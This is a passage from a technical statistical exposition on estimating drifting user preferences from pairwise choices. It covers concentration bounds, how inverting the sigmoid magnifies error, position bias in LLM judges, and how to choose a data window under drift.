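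For a chooser with a memory, the same theorem applies to the running average of the utilities. This average changes slowly late in the record. Round t adds one utility to the t - 1 earlier ones, and all of them lie between -1 and 1, so the average moves by at most 2/t. With a window of 400 rounds, the drift term in round 10,000 is at most about 0.08, however much the individual utilities fluctuate within that range.

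### The independence conditions

The proof uses independence in several places, and they are not equally important.

The calculation in step 1 assumes that option a and the reference option appear independently of each other within a round. This is false when the assistant draws a fixed number of answers, because each answer in one style leaves one fewer answer for the others. With three answers drawn at random from three styles, each style appears with probability 0.70. The concise and detailed styles would both appear in 50% of rounds if appearances were independent, but they actually both appear in 44%. Replacing p² throughout with r, the probability that both options appear in the same round, corrects the calculation. Liu and colleagues use a value of p for the random draws in their algorithm that is low enough for p² to remain a lower bound on r.

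The condition on mp⁴ is also stricter than necessary. At p = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it requires a window of about 74,000 rounds, although we would expect about seven usable rounds in even a hundredth of that. Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rare events. A Chernoff bound, which accounts for how rare the usable rounds are, replaces the condition with mp² ≥ 8 log(2/δ), which is about 3,000 rounds for the same p and δ. For several options, we again put N inside the logarithm.

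Step 2 relies on a more serious assumption, that the choices are independent given the utilities. Suppose choices within a week are correlated, as in the earlier holiday example, but different weeks are independent. We can then apply Hoeffding's inequality to the weekly win rates instead of the daily choices. 400 days contain 57 full weeks, so the limit on |w - q| grows from 0.068 to 0.18, roughly a factor of √7. If the dependence never lasts longer than a fixed number of rounds, the limit grows by a constant factor. If one disturbance affects the whole window, more choices from that window don't reduce the error it causes.

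Whether a week-long mood counts as correlated noise or as a temporary change in utility is partly a matter of definition. If we count it as a change in utility, the choices are again independent given the utilities, and the theorem applies without any adjustment to the sampling term. The mood appears in the drift term instead. This is the better description if the developer wants to know what users want this week rather than their lasting taste.

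Finally, the theorem covers one round at a time. A developer who reads the estimate every day for 401 days has 401 chances to see a large error. To cover T rounds together, we replace δ with δ/T, so that log(4N/δ) becomes log(4NT/δ). In the two-style example, this increases the sampling term by 48%. Liu and colleagues make this adjustment in their regret proofs.

### When earlier answers decide what users see

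An assistant that learns from choices usually starts showing popular styles more often. Earlier answers then influence which comparisons enter the window, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies directly to the win rate.

For example, suppose users like both styles equally, so each wins with probability 0.5. The developer compares them on Monday and repeats the comparison on Tuesday only if the concise style won. Half the time, the concise style loses on Monday and its observed win rate is 0. The other half of the time, it has one win and one fair coin flip, so its observed win rate is 0.75 on average. The expected observed win rate is therefore 0.375, below the true 0.5. The estimate is too low because a loss on Monday ends the data collection, so no later win can offset it.

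Statisticians know this difficulty from bandit problems, in which a learner sees results only for the options it picks. *Informational Confidence Bounds for Self-Normalized Averages and Applications* (2013) explains that the number of observations then depends on their values, so the usual formulas for samples of fixed size do not apply directly. The same can happen with pairwise choices. In *Islands of Stability*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the group behind Theorem 6.1) describe a learner for the Bradley–Terry model that compares one pair until it can order the two with high confidence, then moves to another. The learner has this selection problem, but it assumes fixed preferences and so does not deal with drift.

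The standard replacement for independence is a martingale argument. For each round s in the window, the deviation is X_s - sig(u_s(a)/τ) if the pair appears and 0 if it doesn't. Because the assistant decides what to show before the user chooses, the expected deviation in the next round is 0 whatever happened earlier. This makes the deviations a martingale difference sequence. In the two-day example, the deviations add up to 0 on average, and the bias comes only from dividing by the number of comparisons.

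The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality to such sequences. If each deviation lies in an interval of length 1, the probability that the sum over m rounds has absolute value at least x is at most 2 exp(-2x²/m), the same as for independent choices. If every option appears in every round, the theorem is unchanged even when users' tastes respond to the answers they saw earlier. *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (2026) gives a version for deviations between -M and M. With M = 1, it leads to a limit that is larger only by a constant factor of 2.

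The inequality bounds the sum in terms of all m rounds in the window, but the win rate divides that sum by n, the number of usable rounds. If only a few rounds are usable, the resulting bound on |w - q| is much too large. Combining it with n ≥ mp²/2 changes the factor 1/p in the sampling term to √2/p², which is more than a constant-factor increase when p becomes small.

There are two ways to get a limit that depends on n as it should. One is to prove the limit separately for every possible number of usable rounds and add up the failure probabilities. *An Improved Parametrization and Analysis of the EXP3++ Algorithm* (2017) does this for options whose values stay fixed. For drifting utilities, we can apply the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality to the first k usable rounds in the window, for each k from 1 to m. This puts an extra factor of m inside the logarithm.

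The other way weakens the bound less. Garivier and Moulines prove an inequality for averages with a random number of terms, and they allow the expected values to change over time. They group the possible counts into ranges that grow by a constant ratio, so they need only about log(m) groups instead of treating every count separately. In one version of their result, the failure probability grows by a factor of 4 log(m), and the 2 in the exponent becomes 1.99.

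The following table compares the resulting limits on |w - q|, for a window of 400 rounds and a failure probability of 5%:

| Method | 400 usable rounds | 100 usable rounds | 25 usable rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, if earlier answers have no influence | 0.068 | 0.136 | 0.272 |
| Azuma–Hoeffding over the whole window | 0.068 | 0.272 | 1.086 |
| Separate limit for each possible count | 0.110 | 0.220 | 0.440 |
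| Garivier and Moulines | 0.093 | 0.186 | 0.371 |

With 25 usable rounds, the whole-window limit is above 1, which makes it uninformative because the win rate and the average choice probability both lie between 0 and 1. The limit from Garivier and Moulines is always 37% larger than Hoeffding's for this window. Some increase is unavoidable because, as they note, with a suitable rule for selecting rounds, the deviation exceeds any fixed multiple of 1/√n with a probability that approaches 1 as the record grows. Roughly, a developer who keeps collecting comparisons until one style is unusually far ahead will eventually reach that point.

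The rest of the proof still holds. In each round, both options appear with probability at least r regardless of what happened before, so the number of usable rounds is no more likely to fall short than if the rounds were independent. Lemma D.2 holds for any set of rounds, however the assistant selected them, so the drift term stays the same.

The choice of inequality matters for Liu and colleagues' results. In one of their settings, the learner draws the options it shows from a strategy that depends on earlier rankings, but they still apply Theorem 6.1. They use the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality in that proof only to compare the utility of the options drawn with the strategy's expected utility. The inequality from Garivier and Moulines adds only about log(4 log(m)) under the square root in the sampling term, so the regret bound keeps its form up to logarithms. The whole-window version would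 be too weak. In this setting, apart from logarithms, p shrinks in proportion to (P_T/T)^(1/5) and m grows in proportion to (T/P_T)^(4/5), so p²√m stays about constant and the sampling term would stop shrinking, however long the learner runs.

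## How inverting the sigmoid magnifies error

The same error in the win rate causes a much larger error in the utility estimate when an option wins nearly every comparison than when it wins about half.

### The slope of the inverse sigmoid

The inverse sigmoid is log(p) - log(1 - p), so its slope is 1/p + 1/(1 - p), which simplifies to

1/(p(1 - p)).

The slope is smallest at p = 0.5, where it is 4, and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. Here is what happens when the observed win rate is wrong by 0.02:

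| True win probability | Slope | True log odds | Estimate if the win rate is 0.02 too low | Estimate if it is 0.02 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 | -0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 2.20 | 1.99 | 2.44 |
| 0.99 | 101 | 4.60 | 3.48 | impossible |

When the true win rate is 0.99, an estimate that is 0.02 too low lowers the log odds by 1.12, which is 14 times the change when the true rate is 0.5. This is because the log odds depend on the ratio of wins to losses. Going from 50 wins in 100 to 48 barely changes that ratio, but going from 99 wins to 97 triples the number of losses. If the estimate is instead 0.01 too high, there are no losses and the log odds are infinite.

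In practice the damage is smaller than the slope suggests, because one-sided win rates also vary less by chance. The standard error of a win rate from n independent choices is √(p(1 - p)/n). Multiplying by the slope gives a standard error for the log odds of about

1/√(np(1 - p)).

With 400 choices, the typical error in the log-odds is 0.10 at p = 0.5, 0.17 at p = 0.9 and 0.50 at p = 0.99. The slope of the inverse sigmoid is 25 times larger at 0.99 than at 0.5, but the typical error is only 5 times larger. We multiply this error by τ to get the error in the utility.

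### Sharpening the constant in Theorem 6.1

The theorem needs a single constant that covers every utility between -1 and 1. Liu and colleagues use τ(e^(1/τ) + 1)², which is larger than necessary.

The slope of sig(u/τ) is sig(u/τ) × sig(-u/τ), divided by τ. In their proof, Liu and colleagues replace both factors with the smallest value either can take, sig(-1/τ). But the two factors always add up to 1, so when one is at its smallest, the other is at its largest, sig(1/τ). The true minimum slope is therefore sig(1/τ) × sig(-1/τ)/τ. This is e^(1/τ) times larger than their limit, so we can divide the constant by e^(1/τ):

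τ(e^(1/τ) + 1)²/e^(1/τ) = τ(e^(1/τ) + 2 + e^(-1/τ)) = τ(2 + 2cosh(1/τ)).

No smaller constant works for the whole range, because this one equals the slope of the inverse at the two ends.

| τ | Win rates for utilities from -1 to 1 | Stated constant | Sharper constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.475 to 0.525 | 44.3 | 40.1 |
| 2 | 0.378 to 0.622 | 14.0 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 0.269 to 0.731 | 13.8 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 to 0.881 | 35.2 | 4.8 |
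| 0.1 | 0.00005 to 0.99995 | about 4.9 × 10⁷ | about 2,200 |

Suppose a developer has ten options, shows all of them in every round, and wants a sampling error of at most 0.1 with δ = 0.05 and τ = 1. The stated bound requires about 128,000 rounds. The sharper constant alone reduces this to about 17,300. The theorem also allows for half of the expected usable rounds to be missing, but here every round is usable, so we can halve the number to about 8,600.

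These improvements reduce the wait from 350 years to 24 at one round a day. A normal approximation, which uses the actual variance of the choices instead of Hoeffding's inequality, gives about 3,900 rounds, or 11 years. A service that collects thousands of choices a day could collect enough for any of these estimates, but a developer who relies on one daily choice has to accept a larger error.

In the earlier example with two styles and 400 choices, the same two changes reduce the sampling term from 1.56 to 0.41, so the guarantee is now better than guessing 0.

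### Why both extremes of temperature are bad

At high temperatures, the sharper constant is close to 4τ. At τ = 10, all utilities map to win rates between 0.475 and 0.525, so an error of 0.02 in the win rate becomes an error of about 0.8 in the utility.

At low temperatures, the constant grows roughly like τe^(1/τ). At τ = 0.1, an option with utility 0.5 beats the reference option 99.3% of the time and an option with utility 1 beats it 99.995% of the time, a difference of less than one percentage point.

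The sharper constant is smallest near τ = 0.65, where it is about 4.5. The stated constant is smallest near τ = 1.35, so it overstates how hard it is to learn from moderately decisive choosers.

Both constants describe the worst utility in the range. Low temperatures are actually very good for estimating small utilities, as the standard errors for 400 choices show:

| τ | True utility 0 | True utility 0.5 | True utility 1 |
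|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.202 | 0.206 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.103 | 0.113 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0.094 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.061 | not meaningful |

The last entry is missing because, at τ = 0.1, an option with utility 1 loses only about once in 22,000 comparisons. It will almost certainly win all 400 comparisons, and clipping then sets its estimate to 1. That estimate happens to be correct, but an option with utility 0.5 also has a 7% chance of winning all 400 and getting the same estimate.

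### Is exponential growth unavoidable?

The largest log odds that any option can have against the reference option is 1/τ. The sharper constant grows exponentially in 1/τ, and we would like to know whether a better method could avoid this growth.

Fisher information measures how much a single choice reveals about an unknown number. For the utility of an option, it is p(1 - p)/τ² per choice. The Cramér–Rao bound then says that an unbiased estimate from n choices has a variance of at least

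τ²/(np(1 - p)).

This is the square of the standard error in the table above, so with many choices and no drift, averaging and inverting is about as accurate as an unbiased estimate can be. For an option with utility 1, p(1 - p) is close to e^(-1/τ) when τ is small. Ignoring powers of τ, the number of choices needed for a given accuracy therefore grows like e^(1/τ). The theorem requires it to grow like e^(4/τ) as stated and e^(2/τ) in the sharper version, so most of the stated exponent comes from the proof rather than from the estimation problem.

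Biased estimators have this problem too. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, assume that the log odds of every compared pair are at most log(B) in absolute value. The variance of a single choice can then be as low as about 1/B. They prove that for any fixed number of choices, the worst-case squared error of every estimator goes to infinity as B grows.

Utilities on our scale stay between -1 and 1, so the error can't be infinite, but the same obstacle remains. At τ = 0.1, an option with utility 0.5 wins all of 50 choices with probability 71%, and an option with utility 1 does so with probability 99.8%. Any single estimate for 50 wins out of 50 is wrong by at least 0.25 for one of these two options. We need about 150 choices to expect one loss from the option with utility 0.5 at τ = 0.1, and about 22,000 at τ = 0.05.

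Older work also limits the range of utilities. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (Vojnović and Yun, 2017) studies choice models with various kinds of random noise, including the logistic model's Gumbel errors. It describes a 1999 result by Simons and Yao, who showed that maximum likelihood estimates converge to the truth as the number of options n grows, provided that every pair is compared equally often and the gap between the strongest and weakest options grows more slowly than log(n). The odds between those two options then grow more slowly than any positive power of n, while the number of opponents each option meets grows like n.

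How fast the information disappears depends on the distribution of the noise. Vojnović and Yun also allow normally distributed noise, which makes upsets rarer. Under the logistic model with τ = 0.2, an option with utility 1 loses to the reference option 0.67% of the time. Under a normal model with the same slope at equal utilities, it loses about 0.09% of the time. The utility estimate therefore depends most on the exact form of the model when the win rate is near 0 or 1, which is also where its sampling error is largest.

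### Choosing better comparisons

The lower bounds above apply when we compare an option directly with the reference option. A developer with other options available can do much better by comparing options of similar value.

Suppose τ = 0.1 and the developer wants a standard error of 0.05 for an option with utility 1. Direct comparisons with the reference option would take about 88,000 choices. If there are also options with utilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the developer can instead compare each option with its neighbour and add up the four differences. The better option in each of these pairs wins 92% of the time, so the worse option wins often enough to measure. About 230 choices per pair, or roughly 900 in total, give the same standard error.

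With enough intermediate options, the total barely depends on τ. The exponential dependence is therefore partly a result of Algorithm 1 using only comparisons with the reference option. However, the chain relies on utility differences adding up exactly as the logistic model says, and it doesn't help a developer with only two styles. According to Li and Xu's lower bounds, for a fixed range of log odds, the best achievable error depends on which pairs the experimenter compares and how often.

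The slope of the inverse sigmoid also appears in regret bounds for preference bandits, where a learner picks pairs of options and sees only which one wins. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) defines κ as the largest such slope over all pairs. If rewards lie between -S and S, κ is about e^(2S), which is above 22,000 at S = 5. The paper lists several earlier algorithms for linear rewards whose regret bounds are proportional to κ√T over T rounds.

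Their own algorithm, GINOP, chooses both options in a pair together, favoring two that have high estimated rewards and whose difference is still uncertain. Over time, it increasingly compares good options with each other. These are close in value, so the sigmoid is near its steepest point, where its slope is 1/4. The main term in the resulting regret bound depends on this slope instead of on κ, which appears only in a term that grows much more slowly with T.

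That smaller term can still dominate for many rounds. For linear rewards in d dimensions, the bound is d√(4T) + κd³, up to constants and logarithms. With S = 5 and d = 10, the first term exceeds the second only after about 10¹² rounds. The bound may be pessimistic, because in simulations of 2,000 rounds with 30 options, GINOP had lower regret than all but one of the competing methods and about the same regret as that one.

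Achieving low regret is also easier than estimating utilities accurately. To pick the best style, a learner has to identify a bad style as bad, but it doesn't have to estimate how bad it is. The developer in our example wants to know how strongly users prefer one style over another, so GINOP's result doesn't remove the difficulty of estimating a large difference. The result also assumes that rewards stay fixed.

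### If the temperature is wrong

So far we have assumed that choices follow the logistic model with a known temperature. Errors in these assumptions don't shrink as more choices arrive.

A wrong temperature τ rescales every estimate, and no one can determine the right value from the choices alone, so Li and Xu treat τ as fixed. A developer can get τ from outside information, such as a pair whose utility difference they know. Without such information, setting τ = 1 is only a convention, and the estimates are just log odds.

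A rise in temperature during the record can look like a change in taste, but with several options the developer can check whether all the estimates shrank by the same factor. Suppose three options have utilities of 0.8, 0.4 and -0.6 relative to the reference option, and τ rises from 1 to 2 while the algorithm still assumes 1. The estimates become 0.4, 0.2 and -0.3. Tastes could in principle change in exactly these proportions, but a noisier chooser is a more likely explanation. With only two options, one of them the reference, the developer can't make this check because there is only one estimate.

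The developer could then add control comparisons, for example between a good answer and the same answer with an obvious mistake. If the good answer starts to lose more often, the choosers have probably become noisier.

### Random answers

Some users click without reading. If 10% of the choices are coin flips and the rest follow the model, a true win probability p becomes 0.9p + 0.05:

| True win probability | True log odds | Expected win rate | Estimated log odds |
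|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.590 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.905 | 2.25 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.941 | 2.77 |

A wrong temperature shrinks all log odds by the same factor, but random answers shrink large ones more. The estimate falls by 10% in the top row and by 40% in the bottom row. An option's expected win rate never exceeds 0.95, however good the option is, so its log odds appear to be at most 2.94. The options stay in the same order, but the gaps between the best ones nearly disappear.

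A developer who knows the share of random answers can easily correct for them before inverting. If the share is 10%, the developer subtracts 0.05 from the win rate and divides the result by 0.9. The developer can estimate the share from control comparisons, because a user who chooses at random picks the obviously worse answer half the time. If users get 5% of the control comparisons wrong, about 10% of their answers are random.

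The correction increases the standard error because it moves the win rate to a steeper part of the inverse sigmoid. In the middle row of the table, it restores the correct log odds of 2.94 but doubles the standard error.

### Position bias in AI judges

An AI judge may favour an answer because it comes first or last. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) models this by adding a constant to the utility difference inside the sigmoid. *DIAL* (2026) traces order effects in Bradley–Terry models to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver.

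Let d be the log odds that an unbiased judge would choose the concise answer, and let γ be the bias toward the first position. The log odds are d + γ when the concise answer comes first and d - γ when it comes second. If the developer estimates the log odds for each order and averages the two estimates, γ cancels exactly.

Averaging the win rates before inverting doesn't work as well. With d = 1 and γ = 2, the concise answer wins 95.3% of the time in first position and 26.9% in second position. The average, 61.1%, inverts to log odds of only 0.45. Randomising the order and pooling all the choices gives the same result. The earlier rule of averaging choices first was for repeated comparisons under identical conditions, and the two presentation orders are different conditions.

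*OSCAR* (2026) shows that ignoring a judge's position bias makes the judge look less sensitive to quality than it is. For answers of nearly equal quality, the bias multiplies the log odds by 1 - D², where D is the difference between the win rates of the two positions when the answers are equally good. A judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 75% of the time has D = 0.5, so these log odds shrink by a quarter. If a new version of the judge has a different bias, all the pooled estimates change even though the judge's assessment of quality has not.

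In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the two summaries flipped the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. These figures reflect both position bias and chance. Under the choice model, an unbiased judge that prefers one answer 60% of the time would reverse its verdict in 48% of swapped pairs by chance.

The direction of the flips is more informative. An unbiased judge should pick the first position twice about as often as it picks the second position twice. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports these counts for three judges:

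| Judge | First position both times | Second position both times | Estimated bias term |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | -0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | -0.57 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 1 | 794 | -2.35 |

All three lean toward the second position, but to such different degrees that a developer can't reuse one judge's correction for another.

Removing the bias by averaging log odds loses little accuracy when there was no bias to begin with, provided both orders appear equally often. Other designs can lose more. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a model with extra bias terms found 79% of the top items for an unbiased simulated judge, compared with 86% for the ordinary model.

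A real bias makes even the balanced design somewhat less accurate, because it pushes the win rates toward 0 and 1. With 400 choices and a style whose true log odds are 0.405, a bias of γ = 2 raises the standard error from 0.10 to 0.16.

The developer should average log odds that each come from a win rate over many comparisons, not from a judge's stated confidence in a single comparison. Licht and colleagues give an example in which they swap the order and the labels of two texts. The model's probability of choosing the same text is 0.996, 0.301, 0.803 and 0.651 in the four versions. They average the probabilities and get 0.688, or log odds of 0.79. Averaging the log odds would give 1.68, mostly because of the 0.996. If that were 0.986, the average would fall to 1.36. Licht and colleagues also find that such confidences are often poorly calibrated, so averaging the probabilities is the more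 cautious choice here, even though it shrinks the result.

Swapping the order of the answers can't remove a judge's affinity for particular models, such as its own. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* also includes a term for this affinity. It stays the same when an answer changes position, so in one judge's choices it looks exactly like extra utility. Adding a second judge would show that the two disagree, but not which is right.

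### Warning signs

Frequent clipping suggests a problem. With τ = 1 and 400 choices, an estimate for an option with utility 0.5 would have to be off by almost five standard errors for Algorithm 1 to clip it. If the algorithm clips the estimates for many options, their true utilities may be near the ends of the range, or the assumed temperature may be too high.

Clipping can also hide the order of the options. If the true temperature is 0.5 but the developer assumes 1, options with utilities of 0.6 and 0.8 get estimates of 1.2 and 1.6, and clipping sets both to 1. Keeping the original win rates preserves the order. An assumed temperature that is too low squeezes the estimates toward 0 and causes no clipping, so the temperature can be wrong even when no estimates are clipped.

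The other useful check is calibration on held-out choices, which are choices not used in the estimate. If the model predicts that an option will win 80% of certain comparisons, the option should win about 80% of them. New comparisons with the reference option can reveal drift, but they are little help in detecting random answers, because the estimate reproduces the observed win rate whatever caused it.

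Comparisons between two non-reference options are a stronger test, and Algorithm 1 does not otherwise use them. Suppose that without random answers, option a would beat the reference option 95% of the time and the reference option would beat option b 95% of the time, but 10% of all answers are random. Both observed win rates are then 90.5%, from which the model predicts that a will beat b 98.9% of the time, while the actual rate is 94.8%. In 200 comparisons, b would win about ten times instead of the predicted two.

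No calibration check can detect a wrong temperature τ that stays constant, unless clipping has changed the estimates. The predicted log odds are the difference between two utility estimates, divided by τ. Both estimates contain τ as a factor, so it cancels. A developer with no outside information about τ should therefore report log odds instead of utilities.

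## Choosing how many past choices to use

The best window balances the sampling and drift terms of Theorem 6.1, and its length depends on how fast the utilities move.

### The best window under steady drift

Suppose the fastest-moving option changes its utility by v in every round. The drift term is then about vm. We can write the sampling term as a/√m, where a collects everything that doesn't depend on the window, including the inversion constant, the number of options and the accepted failure probability. The bound is

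a/√m + vm.

Setting its derivative to zero gives v = a/(2m^(3/2)), so the best window is

m = (a/(2v))^(2/3).

At this window, the drift term vm equals a/(2√m), which is half the sampling term. Their total is 3a/(2√m), or about 1.89 a^(2/3) v^(1/3).

For example, suppose tastes drift by 0.002 a day, as in the slow decline from the first section, but the service now collects 200 rankings a day, each covering ten options. The drift per ranking is v = 10⁻⁵. With τ = 1, δ = 0.05 and the sharper inversion constant, a is about 9.3. The best window is about 6,000 rankings, or 30 days:

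| Window | Days | Sampling term | Drift term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.006 | 0.39 |
| 3,000 | 15 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 6,000 | 30 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 12,000 | 60 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 60,000 | 300 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

A window ten times too short roughly doubles the bound, and one ten times too long multiplies it by 3.5. An error of a factor of two raises the bound by only 11% to 14%. Since the best window length m is proportional to v^(-2/3), the developer can misjudge the drift v by a factor of almost three and still choose a window within a factor of two of the best.

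The bound exaggerates the error, but it still leads to a sensible window. Near even odds and at τ = 1, the standard error of one option's estimate is about 2/√m and the actual lag is about vm/2. The mean squared error, 4/m + v²m²/4, is smallest at m = 2/v^(2/3), or about 4,300 choices. The root mean square error is 0.037 with that window and 0.040 with the 6,000 choices the bound recommends.

With one choice a day, v is 0.002, and the same formula gives a window of 126 days and a typical error of 0.22. This error is large compared with a total decline of 0.8 over the whole record.

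### One window for a whole run

Drift is rarely steady, and a learner that acts in every round needs good estimates throughout the run. Liu and colleagues therefore add up the one-round bound over all T rounds. The sampling terms add up to aT/√m. Each change in utility lies inside the window for at most m - 1 rounds, so it is counted fewer than m times, and the drift terms add up to at most mP_T. The summed error is therefore at most

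aT/√m + mP_T,

plus a cost proportional to m for the first rounds, before the window is full. This is T times the earlier expression with v replaced by the average drift, P_T/T. The best window is therefore of order (T/P_T)^(2/3), and the summed error is of order P_T^(1/3) T^(2/3).

Their exact choice, for a learner that sees all N options ranked in every round, is

m = (T/P_T)^(2/3) × (log(4NT/δ))^(1/3).

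The logarithm comes from a, which contains the square root of log(4NT/δ) when the bound must hold in all T rounds at once. Raising a to the power 2/3 turns this square root into a cube root, and the summed error has the same logarithmic factor. The average error per round is of order (P_T/T)^(1/3), up to that factor, so it goes to zero if P_T grows slowly enough compared with T.

In the two-style example with 401 days, P_T = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, the rule gives a window of about 141 days.

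The rule's formula leaves out the temperature, τ. This doesn't affect how the error grows with T, but it matters in practice. At τ = 1, the window that minimises the sharper bound is 1.5 times as long as the rule's. At τ = 0.1, it is about 85 times as long, and using the rule's window makes the bound about six times larger than necessary. These figures are for utilities near the ends of the range. For options close in value to the reference option, low temperatures make estimation easier, and a shorter window is better.

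The rule also requires knowing P_T in advance, and it gives the same window for a slow decline of 0.8 as for a sudden drop of 0.8.

### What more data can achieve

Collecting more choices per day reduces the drift from one choice to the next. Under steady drift, eight times as many choices a day make v eight times smaller and halve the error. The best window then contains four times as many choices but covers half as many days. If tastes never changed, four times as many choices would be enough to halve the error.

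If a record of T choices covers a fixed period, v is proportional to 1/T and the error is proportional to T^(-1/3). This is the standard rate for estimating the value of a Lipschitz function (one whose rate of change is bounded) at a single point. Karlé and Tyagi (2023) prove this rate in *Dynamic Ranking with the BTL Model* for a Bradley–Terry model whose choice probabilities change at a bounded rate. They use a spectral estimator and average the comparisons from about T^(2/3) neighbouring time points. If the probabilities don't change, they can use all the data, and the error falls to order T^(-1/2).

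Bong, Li and colleagues (2020) obtain the same rate in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* by smoothing the comparisons with a kernel. Its width is of order T^(-1/3) as a fraction of the whole period, which again corresponds to about T^(2/3) comparisons per pair.

Both methods can use comparisons from before and after the time of interest. If utilities drift steadily and each side has the same amount of data, the errors from the earlier and later comparisons cancel. A developer who wants today's utility has no later data, so the estimate still lags.

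### Why no method can do much better

To see why the exponent is unavoidable, we construct a difficult sequence of utilities. We divide the record into blocks of m rounds. At the start of each block, we toss a coin to set the option's utility to x or -x for the whole block, where x = τ/√m. Even at the end of the block, the two possibilities are only one standard error apart, so no estimator can reliably distinguish them. Earlier blocks don't help because the coin tosses are independent. Any estimator therefore has an average error of order x.

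There are T/m blocks, and each new block changes the utility by at most 2x, so the total variation is of order T/m^(3/2). For this to equal P_T, the block length m must be of order (T/P_T)^(2/3), the same order as the best window. The summed error, of order xT, is then of order P_T^(1/3) T^(2/3).

This construction also gives lower bounds on regret in bandit problems. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) proves a lower bound of order T^(2/3) when the total variation is fixed. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) describes the version for K options, in which one option is slightly better than the rest and the best option changes after each block. The regret is then at least of order (K V_T)^(1/3) T^(2/3), where V_T is the permitted variation. For rewards linear in d features, *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*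 (2018) derives the same dependence on T and the variation, with d^(2/3) in place of K^(1/3).

The closest result for our problem is in Saha and Gupta (2021), *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*. For preference bandits with K options, they prove a lower bound of order (K V_T)^(1/3) T^(2/3), where V_T measures changes in choice probabilities, and give an algorithm that matches it up to logarithmic factors when given V_T.

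When the learner of Liu and colleagues observes only the options it draws, its bound is of order P_T^(1/5) T^(4/5), which is worse. Saha and Gupta's algorithm competes against a benchmark that can change in every round, so the exponent of 4/5 probably reflects the way Liu and colleagues estimate and explore, rather than a limit of ranking feedback. Saha and Gupta's algorithm avoids the difficulty by directly adjusting the probability of picking each option, without estimating the utilities. A developer therefore could not use it to learn how much users prefer one style over another.

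### When one fixed window is not enough

The rate P_T^(1/3) T^(2/3) applies to the sum of the absolute errors. If we add up squared errors instead, which penalises large errors more, a fixed window is no longer optimal.

Baby and Wang (2019), in *Online Forecasting of Total-Variation-bounded Sequences*, study how to predict the next value of a changing sequence from past values observed with independent noise. Their results apply to choice probabilities because a choice recorded as 1 or 0 equals the choice probability plus noise. For a sequence of length n with total variation at most C, the best possible sum of squared errors is of order n^(1/3) C^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with n. Moving averages with a fixed window can't do better than order √n in the worst case.

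To see where the difference comes from, suppose the utilities jump once in n rounds. With a window of m rounds, sampling error adds about n/m to the sum of squared errors, and the jump adds about m, because old data distort the next m estimates. The sum is smallest, at order √n, when m is also of order √n. A forecaster that detects the jump and restarts its average avoids most of the error from old data, and can use a much longer average the rest of the time.

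Baby and Wang's algorithm, ARROWS, restarts in this way. It averages all observations since the last restart, and compares the averages of neighbouring stretches of data on several timescales. It discards differences small enough to be noise, and restarts when the rest add up to too much variation. It requires the noise level and the length of the sequence as inputs, but not C.

Restarting doesn't improve the worst-case rate for absolute errors. A sum of squared errors of order n^(1/3) C^(2/3) still allows a sum of absolute errors of order n^(2/3) C^(1/3), the same as with a well-chosen fixed window. But real records are rarely the worst case, and restarting suits a record with a few jumps and long stable periods much better than a fixed window does.

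The same exponents also hold for methods very different from simple averaging. *Minimax-Optimal Predictive Flow Matching under Distribution Drift* (2026) obtains them for neural networks trained to generate data from a drifting distribution.

### Fitting a trend

If tastes change smoothly, the developer can estimate the direction of change and correct for the lag. One way is to fit a logistic regression to the choices in the window, with time as the explanatory variable. This models the utility as a straight line over time, and the line's value at the end of the window is the estimate for today. If the drift is steady, this correction removes the lag.

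Fitting a line doubles the standard error for a given window, because the value at the end of the line depends on the estimated slope as well as the average. In the slow decline from the first section, a line through all 401 daily choices has a standard error of about 0.20, only slightly better than the typical error of 0.22 with the best window. With 200 choices a day over the same period, the line's standard error is 0.014, and the typical error with the best window is 0.037.

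If the drift changes by up to w per round, the line leaves an error of up to about wm²/12. For a record that covers a fixed period, w is proportional to 1/T². Balancing wm² against 1/√m gives a window of order T^(4/5) and an error of order T^(-2/5), which falls faster than T^(-1/3). This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the utilities in the coin-tossing construction don't change smoothly.

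A trend line overshoots after a jump in utility. When a third of the choices in the window were made after the jump, the end of the line has reached the new utility. It then continues past it, and when two thirds of the choices are new, it has overshot by about a third of the jump. If the utility dropped from 0.4 to -0.4, the developer would then see an estimate of about -0.67 and conclude that users disliked the concise style much more than they do.

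### A hard window or fading weights

The developer can give older choices gradually less weight instead of dropping them all at once. With exponentially fading weights, a choice from k rounds ago has weight γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1. The developer then takes the weighted average of the wins and inverts the sigmoid as before.

To compare this fairly with a window, we choose γ so that the two averages have the same sampling error. The effective sample size of a weighted average is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For fading weights and a long record, this is (1 + γ)/(1 - γ). It equals the window length m when γ = (m - 1)/(m + 1), so a window of 100 choices corresponds to γ = 0.980.

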